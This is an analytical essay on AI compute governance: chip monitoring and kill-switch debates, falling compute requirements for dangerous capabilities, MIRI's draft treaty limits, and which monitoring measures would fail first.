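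Nvidia made a more serious argument in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the company was under pressure from both the US and China. The Chip Security Act, then before Congress, left open the possibility of remote shut-off features, while Chinese officials alleged that Nvidia's chips already contained backdoors.

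Reber argued that any built-in way to disable a chip remotely would be a gift to hackers, and noted that Nvidia's GPUs are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. He cited the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence made people trust the technology less.

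Sastry and colleagues agree with Reber's main point, that remote shut-off mechanisms create security risks. But neither a chip registry nor customer checks at cloud providers would need such a mechanism. Reber's argument is more of a problem for Shavit's logging firmware. Reber accepts software that monitors a chip's performance if it is open and the user agrees to it. Shavit's firmware would also be open, but an owner who wanted to break the rules couldn't be allowed to switch it off.

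An off switch for AI can be outside the chip, because a data-center operator can cut the power or end a customer's access without any special hardware feature. Heim told Wiblin that he might want "a big red off switch" in data centers, though he admitted that no operator would like it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. They could have one without the kill switches in chips that Nvidia opposes.

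Acceptance abroad may be harder to win. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over whether its H20 chips had backdoors, soon after the United States had allowed their sale again. Nvidia denied that they did. The episode suggests that Chinese officials would treat almost any American monitoring feature as a possible spying device, which would give Chinese buyers another reason to choose domestic chips.

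Shavit anticipated this distrust. He wanted chip designers to publish the designs of their security components so that governments could look for backdoors themselves, and he cited Google's OpenTitan project as a working example. He also warned against asking for too much. Companies, he argued, would accept monitoring that added 1% to the cost of training far more readily than monitoring that added 20%. He also took the history of arms control to suggest that the strictest verification measures can make countries less likely to comply.

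## How falling compute requirements widen the scope again

Data-center monitoring can exempt most people only while dangerous models need a lot of hardware. Developers keep learning to train equally good models with less computation, and chipmakers keep offering more computation for the same money. A compute threshold that covers a dangerous model today may therefore miss an equally dangerous one a few years later. A government could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then have to monitor people who own less and less hardware, eventually perhaps even those with gaming PCs. This is probably the most serious objection to a fixed narrow scope.

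A compute threshold can miss a more capable model while covering a weaker one, even when both come from the same company. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5 because OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. A threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5.

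### How fast the requirement is falling

Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress, although better training data may account for much of it. They usually measure it as the yearly drop in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The standard figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the requirement fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year.

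Newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This guess includes post-training, which the 2024 paper left out.

The highest serious estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and fits a line through them for each level. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. The paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

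All of these numbers are uncertain. Ho notes that trend lines like these are often based on only a few models, and that the method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. He also finds his own best guess hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient, yet their algorithms don't look that different.

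He suggests two explanations, and both affect how quickly small developers can catch up. One is better data, including text written by a stronger model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But a developer who saves compute this way needs a stronger model to imitate, so somebody else has to reach the capability first.

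The other explanation is that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern holds, the headline rates overstate how much someone with a small cluster gains from published ideas. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the compute of a frontier run.

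### A worked example

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the developer wants to finish training in 100 days. At 30% of full speed, this takes about 39,000 H100s. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the number of chips after t years is:

chips = 39,000 ÷ r^t

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After three years | After six years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 4,900 H100s | 610 H100s |
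| 3-fold (Ho's 2024 figure) | 1,400 H100s | 53 H100s |
| 10-fold (Ho's 2026 best guess) | 39 H100s | 1 H100, for about four days |

Heim's 5,000-chip registry would miss every entry in the table.

The table leaves out progress in hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites evidence that the computing speed a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, the same computing power costs about a third as much after three years and an eighth as much after six. With H100s at about $31,000 each, the hardware for the example costs $1.2 billion today. If the compute required also falls to a third each year, the hardware would cost about $16 million after three years and $200,000 after six.

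Gaming cards become relevant in the bottom right corner of the table. An RTX 4090 trains at about a sixth of an H100's speed, so it could do four days of H100 work in a little over three weeks if the model fit into its memory, which it might well not. Heim noted in 2023 that memory had grown much more slowly than computing speed and that large models already took up half a terabyte or more.

Nobody knows whether any of these rates will last six years. At 50-fold a year, the top of Ho's range, one H100 would finish the run in about 20 seconds, which mostly shows that the formula shouldn't be extrapolated that far. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the number of chips needed would fall by 98% in six years.

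### The frontier moves up as well

Pilz and colleagues accept that requirements fall, but reply that the same improvements also help the companies at the top. Their model has two steps. A developer invests i dollars, which buy b operations, and these produce a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Both improvements lower the cost of reaching a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and raise the performance that a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. A new capability therefore appears first at companies with huge budgets, then at firms with moderate budgets, and finally among individuals, by which time the companies with huge budgets have something better.

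The largest companies also keep spending more on compute. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the leading company will use 125 times as much compute in three years as it does today. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, they will be 27 times as efficient by then, and the combined effect will be equivalent to 3,375 times today's compute. A developer that keeps using the same amount of compute will gain only the factor of 27, so the leader's advantage will grow even though both improve.

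Sastry and colleagues relied on much the same reasoning in 2024 when they proposed using powerful models on monitored hardware to prepare defenses.

Whether the reply works depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, a government can monitor the few leading companies and ignore the rest. This may be true of computer security, where a leading developer's model could find software weaknesses and help fix them before an attacker exploits them with a weaker model. Pilz and colleagues add that large companies can run many more copies of their models, so they could keep some defensive advantage even after other developers' models become equally good.

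The reply fails if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a protein model, for which even a much better model may not easily find a cure. A model that its own developer cannot control would be worse still, because the leading developer could hardly rely on a similar model for protection. If the careful companies paused development to work on safety, others would catch up. Pilz and colleagues concede that both compute oversight and defensive AI may be inadequate in such cases, and claim only that watching large developers helps "at least for a time."

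These two views of danger imply opposite changes to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. After three years, a government could raise the threshold to about 10^28 to keep monitoring only the frontier, but would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^24 to keep covering the same capability, even if the compute that capability requires falls only threefold a year.

For some fixed dangers, governments have alternatives to monitoring more computers. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, so that someone with a dangerous biological model would still struggle to make a pathogen. They offer no comparable safeguard against an uncontrollable model, but they mention moratoria on specific areas of research.

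The scope can also widen suddenly. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of MIRI points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model and copies spread, governments would immediately have to monitor small clusters, however much compute the training had taken. Barnett therefore wants rules that stop anyone from training such models.

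### Wiblin and Heim on a limited era

Heim discussed this objection in the June 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris. Wiblin said he didn't think the proposed measures were nearly enough, because on current trends, in about ten years people would be able to train really dangerous models on their home computers.

The two men tried to work out when an individual with $100,000 could train a model like GPT-4, which had cost around $100 million. The cost would have to fall a thousandfold, which is about ten halvings. Heim assumed that the compute requirement halves every year and the price of computing halves every two years, so the cost halves one and a half times a year. He estimated seven to eight years, though his rates give a little under seven. With Ho's threefold figure for the yearly fall in the compute requirement, the wait from 2023 would be just under five years, and with his tenfold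 guess about two and a half.

Heim doubted it would happen that fast. His rate came from image recognition and might not apply to language models, new ideas might get harder to find, and AI companies had stopped publishing their methods. Wiblin replied that each obstacle would add only a year or two when everything else was improving exponentially. He also pointed out that many more people and firms could spend $1 million or $10 million, and could use fewer chips and wait longer.

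Wiblin concluded that compute governance had "a five- or 10-year era." After that, governments would have to deny people hardware much more forcefully, keep it in central locations under constant monitoring, or accept that dangerous models would spread. Heim agreed that restricting access would not work forever and said it "buys us a couple of more years." He hoped defenders would then have the most capable systems. Wiblin found this unnerving because such systems might have to fight each other faster than people could follow.

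Heim took some comfort that the compute used in large training runs was doubling every six months, faster than the compute needed for a given capability was falling. But if Ho's best guess is right, that requirement now falls tenfold a year, while the largest runs grow fivefold. Although leading developers still benefit from both trends, a threshold tied to a fixed capability would become outdated faster than Heim expected.

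### A limit of 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty by MIRI researchers for governments that want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at everything. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware, would have to be in a monitored facility.

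The ban would begin at a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. The limit on clusters fits the limits on training because, by their calculation, 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

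The strict treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues exempts small owners but does not exempt gaming cards by name. They see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so their cluster rule adds up computing power and memory regardless of what the hardware was sold for. A cluster of 48 RTX 4090s would exceed the limit by the performance score in the US export rules, which the draft also uses. The rule exempts someone with one gaming PC, and would exempt a university laboratory with one H100, because these systems are too small. A warehouse with 10,000 gaming cards would clearly be covered, though a rule based on how chips are marketed would miss it.

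The draft still distinguishes between types of chips mainly in its rules on production. Monitors would follow AI chips from the factory to a declared data center, while member countries could freely trade other advanced chips among themselves. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to notice when people buy enough loose AI chips to build a cluster, but they wouldn't have to register every sale.

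So the draft still limits its scope by quantity, but its threshold is about 300 times lower than that of Heim's registry and 6,000 times lower than the cluster threshold in Biden's executive order. Scher and colleagues are surely right that few individuals own 16 H100s. But a small company or university department might, and it would have to move its chips into a monitored facility and use them remotely.

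In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a similar limit, with international monitoring beginning above eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024. Eight of Nvidia's H200s have the same computing speed as eight H100s, while eight of its B200s, announced in 2024, are about as fast as 18 H100s. Scher and colleagues also mention that their own limit might have to come down to eight H100-equivalents.

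Yudkowsky reportedly told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2025 that people could keep their normal gaming GPUs. The source is a listener's recollection of the podcast, so it is weak evidence of his exact terms, but it fits the limit in his book, which is far above the computing power of a single gaming PC. Such an exemption would be a clear retreat from tracking all GPUs sold, though it may not be permanent. The contributor to the book's online appendices who discussed workstation cards thought it would be "not so bad" to ban the best consumer GPUs if necessary, but very costly or impossible to ban laptops.

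Faster gaming cards will also bring ordinary owners closer to any fixed limit. If the cards doubled in speed every two years, a single card would pass 16 H100-equivalents about eleven years after the RTX 4090, or around 2034. Progress has been slower lately, with the RTX 5090 scoring only about 27% higher than the RTX 4090.

### Restricting research to keep the scope narrow

Scher and colleagues recognize that better algorithms would make their limits less effective. They write that if algorithms improved threefold each year, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and they consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. Shavit held a similar view in 2023.

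Scher and colleagues' solution is to restrict the research itself. Governments would prohibit work that makes general AI more capable, and approved training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an official list. Inspectors would interview researchers, and they think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. This would keep gaming PCs out of the treaty, but it would mean controlling what scientists may study, which none of the narrow proposals of 2023 required.

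Scher and colleagues mostly use the threefold rate. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would fall below the monitored range after about four years. At the 20-fold rate that MIRI forecast a month later, this would take about 18 months. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the compute required. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it about sevenfold.

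If the research ban failed, or governments refused to adopt one, they would have to return to lowering the limits. Barnett lists further options in case small clusters could train dangerous models together, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. Checking traffic would involve monitoring ordinary internet connections, even if nobody inspected PCs. Barnett thinks compute governance would likely become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

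### Which measures stop working first?

In a July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten found that monitoring known sites should remain workable as thresholds fall. Inspectors check the chips individually, so a lower threshold adds to the cost without making any one check harder. As a last resort, they can cut the power. Tracking new chips should also remain workable while so few plants can make them. Much lower thresholds might eventually make small secret factories useful, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such factories to be easier to find than the data centers they would supply.

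As compute requirements fall, the first part of monitoring to fail is finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on a test of image-recognition software that found every data center in its sample above that size and missed four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis from public research and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

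There are many more sites below that size, and they look more like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of electricity.

The next table shows how soon the 10^26 FLOP run from the worked example would fit on a cluster below each limit if it still took 100 days.

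| Limit | H100-equivalents | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster threshold in Biden's order | 100,000 | Already below it | Already below it |
| Reliable satellite detection | 10,000 | 15 months | 7 months |
| Heim's registry | 5,000 | 22 months | 11 months |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | 7 years | 3.4 years |

The draft treaty's limit would last longest, but it is about 600 times smaller than what satellites can reliably find. Sixteen H100s in two servers use about 20 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues expect their limit to be hard to enforce and think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may become quite difficult to find. They would rely on sales records, compulsory reports and whistleblowers. Those might work in a country whose government wants to comply, but would give a rival government much less assurance.

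Less drastic proposals have the same problem. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would start regulating clusters at 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would start at 10^18 FLOP/s. Clusters at either limit are much too small for satellites to detect reliably.

Tracking new chips early would make hidden ones easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip went straight into a monitored facility, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Each year without tracking adds to the chips they would have to find, while the number needed for a given capability falls. But their analysis covers only AI accelerators. Millions of gaming cards are already in people's homes, and tracking new data-center chips wouldn't help locate them if they ever became powerful enough to matter.
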